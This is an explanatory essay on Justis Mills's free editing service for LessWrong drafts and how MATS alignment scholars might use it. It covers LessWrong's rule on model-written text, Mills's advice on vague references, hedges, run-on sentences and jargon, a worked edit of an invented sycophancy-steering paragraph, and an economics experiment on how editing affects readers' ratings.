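# Justis Mills's editing of MATS scholars' alignment research posts

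## How a MATS scholar's draft can reach Justis Mills

Justis Mills is a contract editor who gives LessWrong users free feedback on draft posts. LessWrong is a public forum where much research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) first appears. A scholar in MATS, a program that pairs people entering AI safety with research mentors, can ask Mills to read a draft on the same terms as any other user, if the scholar's account meets LessWrong's threshold.

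This open access to Mills's service is the only documented link between him and MATS, and there is no known formal arrangement between them. Mills does not mention MATS in his account of the service, nor does MATS name him on its program pages.

### MATS and the two forums

MATS runs full-time research fellowships of 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. It planned its largest cohort to date for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. The next cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December, according to its *Autumn 2026* page. This was the first autumn cohort, part of a move to three fellowships a year. MATS called participants "scholars" for years and now mostly calls them "fellows", though it still sometimes uses "scholars".

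Sources also expand the name MATS differently, though they mean the same program. Its Substack page still uses "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", while the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *SERI MATS* (the program's early name) has "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security".

MATS traditionally asks scholars for a research plan midway through the program and a talk at a closing symposium. Neither is a forum post, so the scholar and mentor presumably decide whether to write one and who sees it first.

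A scholar who does write one will probably start on LessWrong. *Welcome to LessWrong!* describes the site as a community for improving human reasoning and decision-making, and alignment is one of its many subjects. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is the specialist site. It shares nearly all its features with LessWrong, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, but only members can post to it directly. An older FAQ entry, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put their number at about 50 to 100. Members can also promote other people's work to the Forum, and the same entry directs non-members to start on LessWrong. So a newcomer's research on the Alignment Forum has often started as a LessWrong draft, which is the kind of draft Mills edits.

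### The feedback service

Justis Mills describes the feedback service most fully in *PSA* (2025). An author needs at least 100 karma, a score based on other users' votes on their posts and comments, to see the feedback button in the post editor. The button was at the bottom of the page in 2025, but LessWrong rearranged the editor in 2026, so it may have moved.

Clicking it opens a chat in Intercom, the messaging tool LessWrong's staff use to talk to users, and Mills answers. Many people click without expecting a live editor. If an author clicked by mistake, they can say so and Mills will leave the draft unread. Authors who have switched Intercom off in their settings must switch it back on first. LessWrong's staff pointed this out in *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*, an early notice that also invited people to bring a Google Doc or an idea they hadn't yet written up.

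In the chat, the author says what kind of help they want. If the draft is in LessWrong's standard editor rather than Markdown, Mills can add comments and suggested changes directly to the text. He also writes longer narrative feedback in the chat unless the author declines it. He aims to finish within about a day. The author can ignore any or all of his feedback and doesn't have to credit him. LessWrong pays Mills, so the service is free for the author.

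There is no hard limit on requests. In four years, Mills reports, only one user had to be told they were asking too often, and authors routinely send whole sequences of posts. The main product of a MATS project is often a paper, and Mills will edit a text written for another venue as long as the author also means to post it on LessWrong. If a formal paper will not be posted there but is plainly relevant to the site, he and the staff decide case by case.

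It is unclear how many drafts Mills can handle. In a 2022 EA Forum discussion, *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service*, he wrote that he was handling nearly all the requests, that he had edited 32 posts that month, somewhat more than usual, and that he had room for more. If a quarter of a 120-person cohort each sent him a draft in the program's final month, those 30 drafts would roughly equal that whole load, though nothing indicates that this happens.

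The karma threshold is the more likely obstacle. MATS does not require prior experience in AI safety, and a strong machine learning researcher may arrive without a LessWrong account. When LessWrong launched the service, it told people below 100 karma to ask on Intercom anyway, and said it was especially open to researchers who had written a lot elsewhere but were new to the site. Mills's 2025 account does not repeat the offer, though asking takes only one message.

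The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has its own version. Mills says it requires at least 200 karma, lets users send a Google Doc, and has a different funder, EV (Effective Ventures).

Mills offers to check typos, grammar, clarity, fit for LessWrong, and what he calls sanity, meaning whether the claims and reasoning hold together, short of expert review. He writes in *Editing Advice for EA Forum Users* that many requests are for proofreading or clarity. But one user in the 2022 discussion had received comments on everything from formatting to high-level ideas within 48 hours.

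Mills makes a modest claim about technical drafts, describing himself as numerate enough to follow and "usefully engage with (most) technical submissions". His credentials are in editing. As of 2025 he had worked in and around this community for about a decade, and he once ran a literary review that sent prompt, detailed feedback on every submission. Comments under the announcement give some outside support for his technical claim. One commenter thanked him for 18 months of copy-editing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and another for work on AISafety.info, a site that explains the field to newcomers. Redwood also supplies mentors to MATS, so a scholar's text might conceivably reach Mills through Redwood too, although no source records a case. The thanks are for copy-editing and come from satisfied clients, who are the people most likely to comment, so they do not establish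 that he would spot a flawed experiment.

### The other possible readers

Scholars can get technical feedback from their mentors. MATS tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack, and at the Alignment Research Center, one of the host organizations, two or three hours is not uncommon. The mentor is the reader most likely to know whether the baseline was fair, or whether somebody published the same result last year. But using this time to discuss the writing leaves less of it for the experiments. Mentors also know the project too well to be good judges of clarity, because someone who has heard about a method every week will fill in a missing step without noticing.

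MATS's research managers meet most fellows and mentors weekly. They help with research strategy, stalled work and coordination, but MATS does not list editing among their duties. A research manager is well placed to advise that a post should wait for the last experiment or be split in two, but less obviously suited to edit its prose.

A scholar can also ask another scholar to read the draft, but will usually have to return the favor in the same busy final weeks. A reader from the same stream (a group of fellows working on a shared agenda) can question the method. If the post is for LessWrong at large, a reader from a distant track is useful because they will stumble on every undefined term, as a biosecurity fellow might when reading about the internals of neural networks.

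Mills is more like the second scholar than the first, except that reading other people's drafts is his job. He has no stake in the project and has seen hundreds of posts written for the same audience. Getting his feedback takes 100 karma and about a day. If a scholar sends him a draft before the mentor has approved the result, he may end up making the writing clearer when the result itself is wrong.

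A scholar can get feedback from a language model in seconds, without meeting any threshold. But it is the only one of these sources of feedback whose use can get a post rejected.

### Mills's case against relying on a model alone

Mills runs posts for his own blog through several language models, and in 2025 he advised authors to try both a model and the feedback service and keep whatever combination they liked. He said then that models missed the subtler inconsistencies in a draft, and that their rewordings "for clarity" often changed the meaning and nearly always made the prose more like the models' own. He acknowledged that an editor could be expected to say this.

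In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026), Mills argues at length that writing is evidence of thinking. People who try to explain something they don't understand produce a mess until they sort out the idea. A model breaks that connection because it will write clear prose around a vague thought. In his example, an author with a muddy argument asks the model to find flaws in it, the model makes up some issues, and the author adds a hedge (a "might" or an "I suspect") for each. The result has citations and plenty of caveats but no considered thought. His other reason for not letting a model write is that such prose is tiring to read, and readers who recognize it leave.

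Mills also describes using Claude when he was revising the abstract of an academic paper to satisfy reviewers. He had a deadline and a client who encouraged him to use AI, and he had Claude write a new version. It looked good to him, but he rewrote the abstract from scratch anyway. Only then did he see that Claude's version had included unnecessary material and stressed unimportant points. He then asked Claude to review his own version and accepted one of its two small suggestions. He adds in a footnote that he does not use language models to make edits for the LessWrong service.

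One commenter objected that Mills could not know how often readers spot a model's prose, since anyone who fails to spot it never finds out. The commenter then had two models survey the blind tests. According to their surveys, most readers do no better than chance, while people who use models heavily do better. This is weak evidence, and most of the tests concerned models from 2023 and 2024. The objection still seems right as far as it goes, and Mills partly conceded it. He answered that he advises against using a model's prose the way one advises against cave diving, because the few experts can ignore him and the people making the mistake do not know they are making it.

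However, the objection does not address the abstract. If a model changes "the probe may track deception" to "the probe tracks deception", the scholar publishes a claim they do not hold, whether or not anyone recognizes the style. We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, and newer models may do it less. But the error is hard for the author to catch because the new sentence reads well.

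### LessWrong's rule on model-written text

LessWrong's staff give much the same reason for their current rule, which they announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026). They want a post to be testimony, something its author believes and can answer questions about. The earlier guideline, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, required authors using AI assistance to spend at least a minute per 50 words, include only what they had verified, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The staff admit that this amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

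The new rule requires authors to put model output in a block that carries the model's name. Model output includes text that a model wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. Authors don't have to label light editing by a model, code, or their own write-up of facts and arguments found with a model's help, provided they don't borrow the model's wording. Software scans each post and automatically rejects those that score too high outside the labeled blocks, and this now applies to established users as well as new ones. A new user who submits a post made up largely of labeled blocks will probably not get it approved. None of these restrictions apply to edits that Mills makes by hand.

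Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 MATS scholars, objected most pointedly. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the audio to a model along with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. Taken literally, the rule would have required him to label several of his best-known posts, and he expected readers to see the label as a sign of "slop" and skip them. He would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He proposed a tag showing how much a model had contributed, and then a simpler test of whether the author stands by the text as fully as if they had written it.

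The staff rejected the tag because readers of a post marked as half machine-written still couldn't tell whether a line like "I was surprised by this" described a person's real surprise. They accepted the second test in principle but did not trust authors to apply it, because they had seen even high-karma users misjudge their own text. They agreed with Nanda almost entirely about his own case, saying that cleaning up dictation is a separate matter and that his posts had scored zero on their detector. Suggesting changes to a few scattered sentences is fine, they said, but rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs is not. An author who has gone further but stands behind every line can ask on Intercom before publishing for permission to skip the label.

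A scholar with Nanda's record can expect people to consider their work seriously, but a beginner has less assurance of that. When one first-time poster on LessWrong published an introduction to AI safety research, a moderator commented that the post was borderline under the site's policy on model-written text. The author, whose second language was English, replied that they had written it themselves and had used Claude for formatting and for a couple of sentences they could not get right. By this account the editing was light, but the phrases a reader picked out as typical of a model were broad scene-setting lines about black boxes and the future of humanity, which a model often supplies when a writer is unsure how to begin. The author said that next time they would ask for opinions or suggestions instead. Mills offers these, but someone publishing a first post will seldom have the 100 karma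 needed to request them.

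## What the edits change in a research draft

Mills described the changes he most often suggests in *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* (2022), a self-editing guide based on drafts people had sent him. He lists four faults, in decreasing order of confidence: "this" without a clear referent, stacked hedges, run-on sentences, and too few links, images, examples and commas. He invented all the guide's examples, so none of them shows an edit to a MATS scholar's draft, and he doesn't vouch for the claims in them.

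### "This" without a clear referent

In one of Mills's examples, an author writes that key figures have shortened their timelines (their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive) because major advances keep coming. The next sentence begins "This is especially worrying", where "This" could mean the forecasts or the advances. The author then compares "this" with talk a few years earlier of an "AI winter", a slump in the field. Talk is more like a forecast than a technical advance, so readers can infer that "this" means the forecasts, but only by reading on and then going back.

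Mills recommends searching the draft for "this" (and "that", which causes less trouble) and replacing it with what it refers to wherever the meaning is unclear. Often adding a noun is enough, as in "this shift". University Affairs' *Simple tricks to add clarity in complex sentences* recommends a narrower search for a period followed by "This", and revising if the next word is a verb.

An unclear "this" can make it impossible to tell what the author meant. Milder cases may waste only a few seconds each, but Mills finds that they add up and do more than anything else to make the posts he reviews feel hand-wavy, as if the author weren't sure what they were saying. *Academic writing* (2024), a blog post on the same fault, gives an example closer to research: "Wang et al. found X. This implies Y." It suggests writing "This finding implies Y" instead. In a results section, a measurement, a comparison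 and an interpretation often appear within two sentences of each other, and a bare "this" could refer to any of them.

Users seem to remember best Justis Mills's advice about "this", "that" and "things". One commented under his 2025 announcement that his constant reminders had made their writing 10% clearer, which was presumably a guess. By contrast, a reader of the 2022 guide said that Grammarly kept flagging their "This" sentences, but that they nearly always judged the sentence clear and left it alone. The software may flag too much, but authors are poor judges of their own clarity because they already know what they meant. Mills himself found a stray "this" in the guide while editing it.

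### Stacked hedges

Mills approves of hedging where the author is uncertain. He complains that people on LessWrong learn to see hedges as a sign of responsible thinking and then add them out of habit. Reading the sentence literally is the way to catch excess hedges.

In an example about insect suffering, Mills removes only the outer layer of doubt. The author writes that "it may be that", if insects' suffering matters morally at all, "I believe it could swamp" almost any other consideration about animal welfare. Taken literally, the author is speculating about what they believe. Mills's version begins with "I believe" and says that if insects can suffer in a morally relevant way, their total suffering "might exceed that of larger animals". He keeps "if" because insects may not suffer in that way, and "might" because the total is uncertain even if they do. One commenter objected that people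 don't have direct access to their own beliefs. That is arguable, but an author who wants to make that point should do so on purpose.

Mills also gives an example of an edit that would go too far. A typical writing guide would have the author state flatly that insects suffer more in total than larger animals, which he considers misleading. Removing hedges can mislead readers of research posts too. Suppose a scholar has tested a method on one model and thinks there is a 70% chance that it works on a second. "The method may work on the second model" reports that belief fairly, even if the method turns out to fail. Changing the sentence to "The method works on the second model" would create a claim that, by the scholar's own estimate, has a 30% chance of being false. If the scholar is well calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance turn out to be true, removing the hedges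 from ten such claims would put about three false statements in the post.

So Mills's rule is to hedge exactly as much as necessary, and not to hedge the same claim several times in the same way.

### Run-on sentences

Mills suspects that beginners pick up long sentences from LessWrong's best-known authors, some of whom write breathlessly, with little punctuation. He thinks the style is fine for people who are good at it. Very long sentences are harder for him to follow because he tends to hear text in his head as he reads, and he thinks writers also get lost in them and become vague.

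In Mills's example, an imaginary author claims in one 49-word sentence that mesa-optimizers are a worry even if the outer optimizer is myopic, that nobody has a promising solution, and that interpretability tools (tools for examining a model's internal workings) could help. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. The outer optimizer is the training process that produced the model. An optimizer is myopic if it pursues only immediate results.

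Mills breaks the run-on into three sentences. He also adds the missing reason for the worry, which is that a myopic training process might still produce a mesa-optimizer that isn't myopic. He has no search command for finding run-ons, but his goal for the repair also works as a test. Readers should be able to disagree with one point at a time, instead of having a vague feeling that something is off.

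The rewrite also strengthens the author's endorsement of interpretability tools, a change Mills doesn't discuss. His imaginary author had no "promising solutions" and said only that "robust" interpretability tools "could help". In the new version, the tools "seem promising". An author might accept this without noticing. The risk is greater with whole-sentence rewrites than with small changes. Mills warns that an outside editor may lack the time or boldness to suggest such rewrites, and recommends that authors do them themselves.

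### Too few links, images, examples and commas

Mills's last piece of advice is to write for people who know significantly less than the intended audience, because authors overestimate how much readers know and how closely they pay attention. Even experienced readers may understand a term differently. Mills has seen people use "Goodhart" to mean either that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a goal, or that stated and intended objectives diverge dangerously when pushed to the limit, so a reader who sees only the word has to guess which is meant.

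An author can test a borrowed term by looking up its source. Mills's example is the "fire alarm", from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky argues that people who see signs of a fire often do nothing because they fear looking foolish. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but people act on it because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He says there will be no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities.

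Mills's imaginary author writes that it is past time for someone to "pull the fire alarm", but that it is unclear what the mechanism is or who could pull it. A simple edit would add a link to Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay and a comma before "but". An author who looks up the essay to link it, though, will find that Yudkowsky's main point is that there is no alarm to pull. Mills therefore drops the metaphor. In his final version, it is past time for everyone to know that AGI is dangerously close, and the open question is how best to tell the labs, governments and the public.

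An edit that starts with a missing link can end up changing the claim. Mills adds that an author sometimes tries to replace a term and finds that they had no clear meaning in mind. He thinks it is good to discover this, and he later built on the same idea in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*. Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, similarly writes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) that he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up.

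The advice about links drew the most disagreement. One commenter preferred definitions in the text or a footnote, because links break, readers may be offline, and the linked page may define the term differently from the author. Another said that every link interrupted their reading. Mills replied that such objections were part of why he ranked this advice last. He sees a link mainly as better than nothing, and would explain a central term in the author's own words.

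### Dense writing in a MATS post

*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) summarizes a research program on how the rewards a system receives in training shape its values. The "shards" are learned pieces of computation that steer behavior in particular situations. A MATS team working under John Wentworth produced the post, according to its opening note, but nothing indicates that Mills edited it.

One reader, who knew the theory well enough to add points of their own, worried that the overview moved too fast for newcomers. They pointed to a sentence about simple learners that "internalize lots of representable-by-them in-distribution proxies for reinforcement". They said they could follow it with careful thought, but that the post was closer to "shard theory 201" than "shard theory 101".

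The sentence has no vague "this" and no surplus hedges, but its terms make it hard to read. An example from earlier in Udell's post could have helped. In it, a baby happens to get a lollipop. Sugar is rewarding, so the baby also learns to reach for bright red discs and to cry, because those things tended to come before the sugar. The discs and the crying are "proxies" for the reward. The plain version loses the meaning of "in-distribution", which is that the proxies need to predict reward only in situations like the ones in training. An editor would do better to keep the term and put the baby example next to it. Nanda similarly advises using jargon to be precise, but not to sound smart.

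In the post, Udell described shard theory as a research program and then discussed what would follow "if shard theory is true". Another comment pointed out that a research program can't be true or false, and asked for clearly stated hypotheses that a test could confirm or refute. Udell agreed that the phrasing was sloppy and suggested "the right basic outlook on RL agents" instead (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). The new phrase fixes the wording but doesn't state any testable hypotheses.

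### Technical work for lay readers

Mills did help edit a piece for people with no background in the field. It appears in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, which a user called Justis posted on the EA Forum. Mills gives Justis as his username there. The Long Term Future Fund had given the science writer Chris Patrick and Mills a grant to interview AI safety researchers and explain their work to educated lay readers. Patrick was the main recipient, and Mills helped with editing, subject knowledge and general support.

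Their subject was WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues describe training it by imitation learning (copying human demonstrations) and then by human feedback. They required it to collect references as it browsed so people could judge its factual accuracy more easily. The explainer uses almost none of this vocabulary. It compares the references to Wikipedia's citations, which a reader can click to check an answer. It describes training as rewarding true answers and punishing false ones, and it illustrates the long-term worry with an imaginary "GPT-10" that edits Wikipedia to support its own false answers.

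This makes the idea much easier to grasp, but it is somewhat less accurate. The explainer's introduction describes WebGPT as a model "whose lies can be caught", whereas Nakano and colleagues claim only that references make checking easier. In an interview quoted in the explainer, Jacob Hilton distinguishes "saying false things" from "deliberately trying to trick us", but the word "lies" conflates the two. It is unclear whether Patrick or Mills chose the word.

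Their one strong safeguard was to publish nothing without the researcher's final approval. They interviewed two researchers, but under this rule they could publish only the WebGPT piece, because the other researcher never replied. Mills also concluded that such work needs a subject expert other than the busy researcher, and that most talented science writers don't have the expertise.

### An invented paragraph in four steps

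Here is an invented paragraph of the kind a scholar might write, with all four faults.

> We applied a CAA vector, and sycophantic answers fell from 48 to 31 out of 100. This suggests that steering may reduce sycophancy. It might also do so in other models, but we tested only one. We haven't checked whether the steered model now also disagrees with users who are right.

Start with "this". "This suggests" could refer to the drop or to the missing check, so it becomes "This drop suggests". Writing out the later "this" shows that the author is making one claim about the tested model and another about the rest:

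> This drop suggests that steering could reduce sycophancy in the model we tested. It might also do so in other models.

The next edit cuts hedges. The claim about the tested model has five ("suggests", "may", "possible", "could" and "potentially"), but it needs only one, because the only doubt is whether the result would hold beyond these 100 answers. The edit keeps "might" because nobody has tried another model.

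> This drop suggests that steering reduces sycophancy in the model we tested, and it might do so in other models.

An editor who went further and wrote "Steering reduces sycophancy" would have turned a result from one model into a general claim, and a single model where steering failed could refute that claim.

The edit splits the run-on opening into three sentences and replaces the unclear "it" with "the steered model". It also moves the mention of the missing check to the end of the paragraph, so that "This drop" comes right after the description of the drop.

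> We applied a CAA vector to one model. Sycophantic answers fell from 48 to 31 out of 100. We haven't checked whether the steered model now also disagrees with users who are right.

Last, the terms need explaining. A newcomer may not know what CAA is, or what counts as sycophantic. With a definition and an example added, the whole paragraph reads:

> We tried to make one language model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. For example, a user might insist that 91 is prime and ask the model to confirm it. We steered the model with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which shifts its internal activity away from a pattern typical of sycophantic answers. Sycophantic answers fell from 48 to 31 out of 100. This suggests that steering reduces sycophancy in this model, and it might in others. We haven't checked whether the steered model now also disagrees with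 users who are right.

The edited version is almost twice as long. It keeps both counts, the sample size of 100, and the fact that the author tested only one model. "Suggests", "might" and the closing sentence preserve the uncertainty.

### Line edits and sanity checks

All four steps were line edits, which are meant to change the wording but leave the claim intact. Mills offers sanity checks as a separate kind of help, but the guide's closing example shows how easily a line edit can change the claim. His imaginary author writes that the general consensus is that no current research direction seems likely to be promising yet. Mills rewrites this to say there is "no consensus view" that any of them are especially promising. If half of all researchers had high hopes for interpretability and the other half had none, the rewrite would be true and the original false. In a real draft, the editor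 should ask the author which one they mean.

Someone sanity-checking the invented paragraph would first ask who decided which answers were sycophantic, whether they knew which ones came from the steered model, and whether both runs used the same 100 prompts. An editor can't answer these questions by rewording the paragraph.

Whether the runs used the same prompts affects the statistics. If they used separate random samples, the fall of 17 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points. If they used the same prompts, the interval depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 17 answers stopped being sycophantic and nothing else changed, the interval is about 10 to 24 points. But if all 48 sycophantic answers improved while 31 others became sycophantic, the interval just reaches zero, and steering may have done little except change which answers were sycophantic.

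The edited paragraph reads equally well in all of these cases. Mills might think to ask about the prompts, but the scholar has to check the data for the answer, and the mentor is better able to judge it. It makes sense to settle this before the line edit, since the answer could change the sentence about what the drop suggests.

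## What acknowledgments show and how editing affects readers

Readers can't tell from a clean paragraph whether Mills edited it, but they can check the post's acknowledgment, a note at the top or bottom where the author thanks people who helped. There is no confirmed case of an author thanking Mills in a MATS post. That is only weak evidence that he hasn't edited any, because most people he helps don't credit him.

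### Whom MATS scholars thank

Leon Lang, a scholar in the winter of 2022–23, wrote *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* as part of the program. In his opening note, he thanks Magdalena Wache for feedback on "a recent version" and Alex Turner for feedback on "an early version". Udell's overview of shard theory, from the previous summer, opens with thanks to Turner, Quintin Pope, Charles Foster, Steve Byrnes and Logan Smith. Turner and Pope developed the theory, so their feedback was presumably more about the ideas than the writing.

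Notes like these give readers limited information about the help a scholar received. If a scholar thanked Mills for "proofreading", readers could infer that he had corrected spelling, grammar and perhaps wording. "Feedback" could mean anything from one remark in a meeting to several pages of objections, and Mills's could include any service he offers, such as a sanity check. The note also wouldn't establish that the scholar had used the LessWrong service, since Mills edits for other clients too.

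Readers could not conclude in either case that Mills endorses the result. Authors can ignore his comments, and they can add experiments or introduce mistakes after he has read the draft. Udell's note ends with the usual disclaimer, "All mistakes are my own", but authors who leave it out are equally responsible for their mistakes.

The quality of a post's writing is no better a guide to who edited it. LessWrong's *LLM-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a wiki page on delusions that chatbots may cause or worsen, lists a study that Tim Hua posted on 26 August 2025. Hua had one language model play users who were becoming psychotic, and compared how eleven models responded. The moderator who added the study to LessWrong's curated posts praised it as very clear and well written. Hua thanks MATS for computing support, which connects the study to the program but doesn't show who, if anyone, edited the draft.

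Lang's readers know who helped but can't tell how much the help changed. Hua's writing is clear, but he may simply write well, or he may have had help from a colleague or an editor other than Mills. There is some demand for such editors. *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service* includes a remark from a colleague whom about ten people had asked in the past year about finding one.

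### Estimating edited posts from credits

Justis Mills lets authors decide whether to credit him. He enjoys being credited but says "most people don't" do it, and he won't mention his work on a post if the author hasn't. He tells EA Forum users the same. Counting the posts that thank him will therefore miss most of the ones he edited, and under this policy he wouldn't confirm whether he edited any of the others.

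Suppose someone read every MATS post and found six that thanked Mills. If 30% of the scholars he helped had credited him, he would have edited about 20 posts. If only 10% had, he would have edited about 60. "Most people don't" implies a rate below 50%, and so more than 12 edited posts, but it doesn't set an upper limit. Scholars could also credit him at a different rate than LessWrong users in general. Lang and Udell both put their thanks in the first lines of their posts, and scholars who do this may be more willing than other users to add an editor's name.

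The same reasoning applies to a single post with no credit. Suppose Mills had edited 20 out of 100 MATS posts, and one in five of the posts he edited included a credit to him. Four posts would then have a credit, and the other 96 would include 16 that he had edited and 80 that he had not. A reader who picked one of those 96 at random would have about a 17% chance of picking a post he had edited, only slightly below the 20% chance before checking for a credit.

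### What users report

Several users describe lasting effects from Mills's feedback. One commented on his 2025 announcement that he had pointed out a number of their recurring faults, and that this would improve all their future writing as well as the post he had edited. A user commenting on *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* described a "Shoulder Justis", an imagined editor who tells them to replace "it" and "this" with real nouns. They called the change perhaps the most noticeable improvement in their writing in the last few years.

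Another user asked questions during the edit and got exactly the kind of feedback they wanted. Some of it led to further realizations about what to change and how to think about the subject. They then prioritized other work, and the draft was still unpublished when they recommended the service. An edit like that may help the author a lot even if no post is ever published that could credit the editor.

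Mills writes in the 2022 guide that most users seem satisfied and ask for more feedback later, though he admits he is biased. Repeat requests are better evidence than compliments, because an author who found the first round useless would have little reason to ask again. He doesn't say how many people come back.

All this testimony is self-selected, and there is no sign that any of these commenters was a MATS scholar. The commenters also describe their own impressions of their writing, not how readers responded to it.

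### An experiment with edited papers

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, directly tested how editing affects readers, though with economists instead of alignment researchers. They collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. One improved the structure and the other polished the sentences. The students then checked that the edited version kept their meaning.

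Thirty economists with PhDs each rated ten papers, five in the original version and five edited. Nobody saw both versions of the same paper, and the researchers didn't tell the economists that some papers had been edited. Only six guessed that the study was about writing. Separately, 18 writing experts rated the papers' prose.

The writing experts scored the edited versions 1.22 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.6 standard deviations. The economists' ratings of the papers as a whole rose less, by 0.4 points or 0.2 standard deviations. Their other answers are easier to interpret:

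| Economists' average estimate | Original | Change after editing | Approximate 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance they would accept the paper for a conference | 59% | +8.4 points | +3 to +14 |
| Chance that a good journal would publish it | 33% | +4.1 points | 0 to +8 |
| Chance they would reject it as an editor without sending it to referees | 48% | −5.1 points | −12 to +2 |

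The conference result has the strongest statistical support. The interval for the journal result only just excludes zero, and the interval for the last result includes it. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite research at one economics journal in which being a former colleague of an editor raised an author's chance of avoiding desk rejection by 3.7 percentage points.

Editing seemed to help weak writers most. Among the 15 papers whose original versions the writing experts rated worst, the chance of conference acceptance rose by 11.1 points, compared with 5.8 for the other 15. However, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time even if editing helped both groups equally. The evidence that editing improved the weaker papers' prose more is much stronger than the evidence that it improved their chances of acceptance more.

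Two of the three researchers, Lines and Ross, worked for the consultancy whose editors revised the papers, so they had an interest in the outcome. The three reduced the risk of bias by registering the experiment in advance. Feld and colleagues published a journal version in 2024.

An older experiment found the opposite. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts rated the more readable versions lower. Feld and colleagues reply that they had many more papers, used professional editors where Armstrong did the rewriting himself, and showed readers whole papers. They also think attitudes to plain language have changed since then. Their study is stronger, but two experiments in other fields are weak evidence about alignment research.

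There is good reason to expect a similar effect on LessWrong. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, and many forum readers presumably spend no longer on a post. But Mills's edits are probably lighter. At six hours each, the 32 posts he handled in one month of 2022 would have taken 192 hours, more than a full-time job. He also offers to check arguments, whereas Feld and colleagues told their editors to leave the content alone. A post he checked might be rated higher because it had become more accurate, an effect the experiment was designed to exclude.

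### Why presentation matters to a scholar's career

MATS scholars have only a short time to build a record. Lang, who later worked toward a PhD in Amsterdam, has pointed out that MATS mentorship is shorter than PhD supervision, which lasts several years. He thinks people often need those years to develop good research taste. An employer considering a scholar after a few months in the program may have little to go on besides a mentor's opinion and one or two pieces of writing.

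MATS highlights some of that writing in its collection of alumni profiles. It mentions that Thomas Larsen, who took part in two cohorts, wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety while in the program. He continued his MATS work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. The profiles also list Nina Panickssery, who was in the summer 2023 cohort under Evan Hubinger, as an employee of Anthropic.

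MATS chose these profiles to show what its alumni have achieved, and people who can write a good overview of a field might have found such jobs anyway. The profiles show that a scholar's writing can become part of a public record that employers see, but they don't show that the quality of the prose got anyone hired.

If a hiring panel responded to edited work as the economists did, editing would make a worthwhile difference. Going by the economists' averages, an author who submitted 100 papers to a conference could expect about 59 acceptances without editing and 67 with it. Free editing would matter most to scholars who can't pay for it. Feld and colleagues make this point about science in general, arguing that when reviewers reward good English, researchers who don't write it well or can't pay an editor are at a disadvantage, and others may miss their ideas.

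### Whether clear writing exposes errors or hides them

Mills argues that clear writing makes a post easier to criticize. He says the final rewrite in his 2022 guide is "easier to disagree with", partly because its claims are more direct. He also warns that ambiguity can overload readers until they start skimming without realizing it, and skimming readers are unlikely to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow. He admits that writing so plainly can be uncomfortable.

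Lang's post shows how this can work, although nothing connects it to Mills. Lang had noticed that he and others were asking whether they agreed with shard theory. He decided the question was confused because the theory was really a collection of related claims, so he set out to list the main ones for people to judge separately. A reader asked about "shard theory" as a whole can only give a general impression, and the author learns little from it.

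The opposing worry is that readers will give well-edited research more credit than it deserves. The experiment offers some support for this, because the economists rated the same research more highly when it was better written. Their scores for the papers as a whole rose by about as much as their scores for the writing (0.2 standard deviations in each case), so they don't seem to have judged the research separately from the writing. If two scholars had the same flawed result, the one with the better editor might get more votes for it.

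The editors' instructions add to the problem because they included "Remove hedging", with examples such as "I would argue", along with a reminder that some statements need qualifying. Feld and colleagues confirmed that the technical content hadn't changed. But an author can still sound more certain of what the same data and equations mean, and that may account for some of the higher ratings. Mills's rule of hedging exactly as much as necessary is safer here.

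Feld and colleagues answer that gatekeepers shouldn't ignore writing, because being understandable is part of what makes a paper good. They would rather give struggling researchers more help. That is a fair answer for a sound paper that few people can follow, but it doesn't address a clear paper that is wrong. The economists may also have underrated the original versions because they couldn't find the main point in a few minutes, in which case editing made their ratings more accurate. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it had no independent measure of each paper's quality.

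Mills's argument also has a gap, because clear writing exposes an error only to someone who is looking for one. Feld and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Benjamin Freeling and others in which better-written abstracts improved undergraduates' understanding of the text and made them more confident in that understanding. Better understanding should help readers find mistakes, but more confidence could make them stop looking too early.

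A more direct test would be to plant the same error in the original and edited versions of a post and count how many readers found it. Suppose 10 of 50 readers caught the error in the original. If 25 of 50 caught it in the edited version, Mills would be right that editing exposes mistakes. If only 10 of 50 caught it in the edited version but the ratings still went up, editing would have improved the author's standing without making the mistake easier to find.

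Both effects could also occur in the same post, with careful readers finding the error while hurried ones upvote the post for its prose. In that case, a forum has an advantage over a conference committee, because a LessWrong reader who finds the error can explain it in a comment under the post, where the hurried readers might see it.
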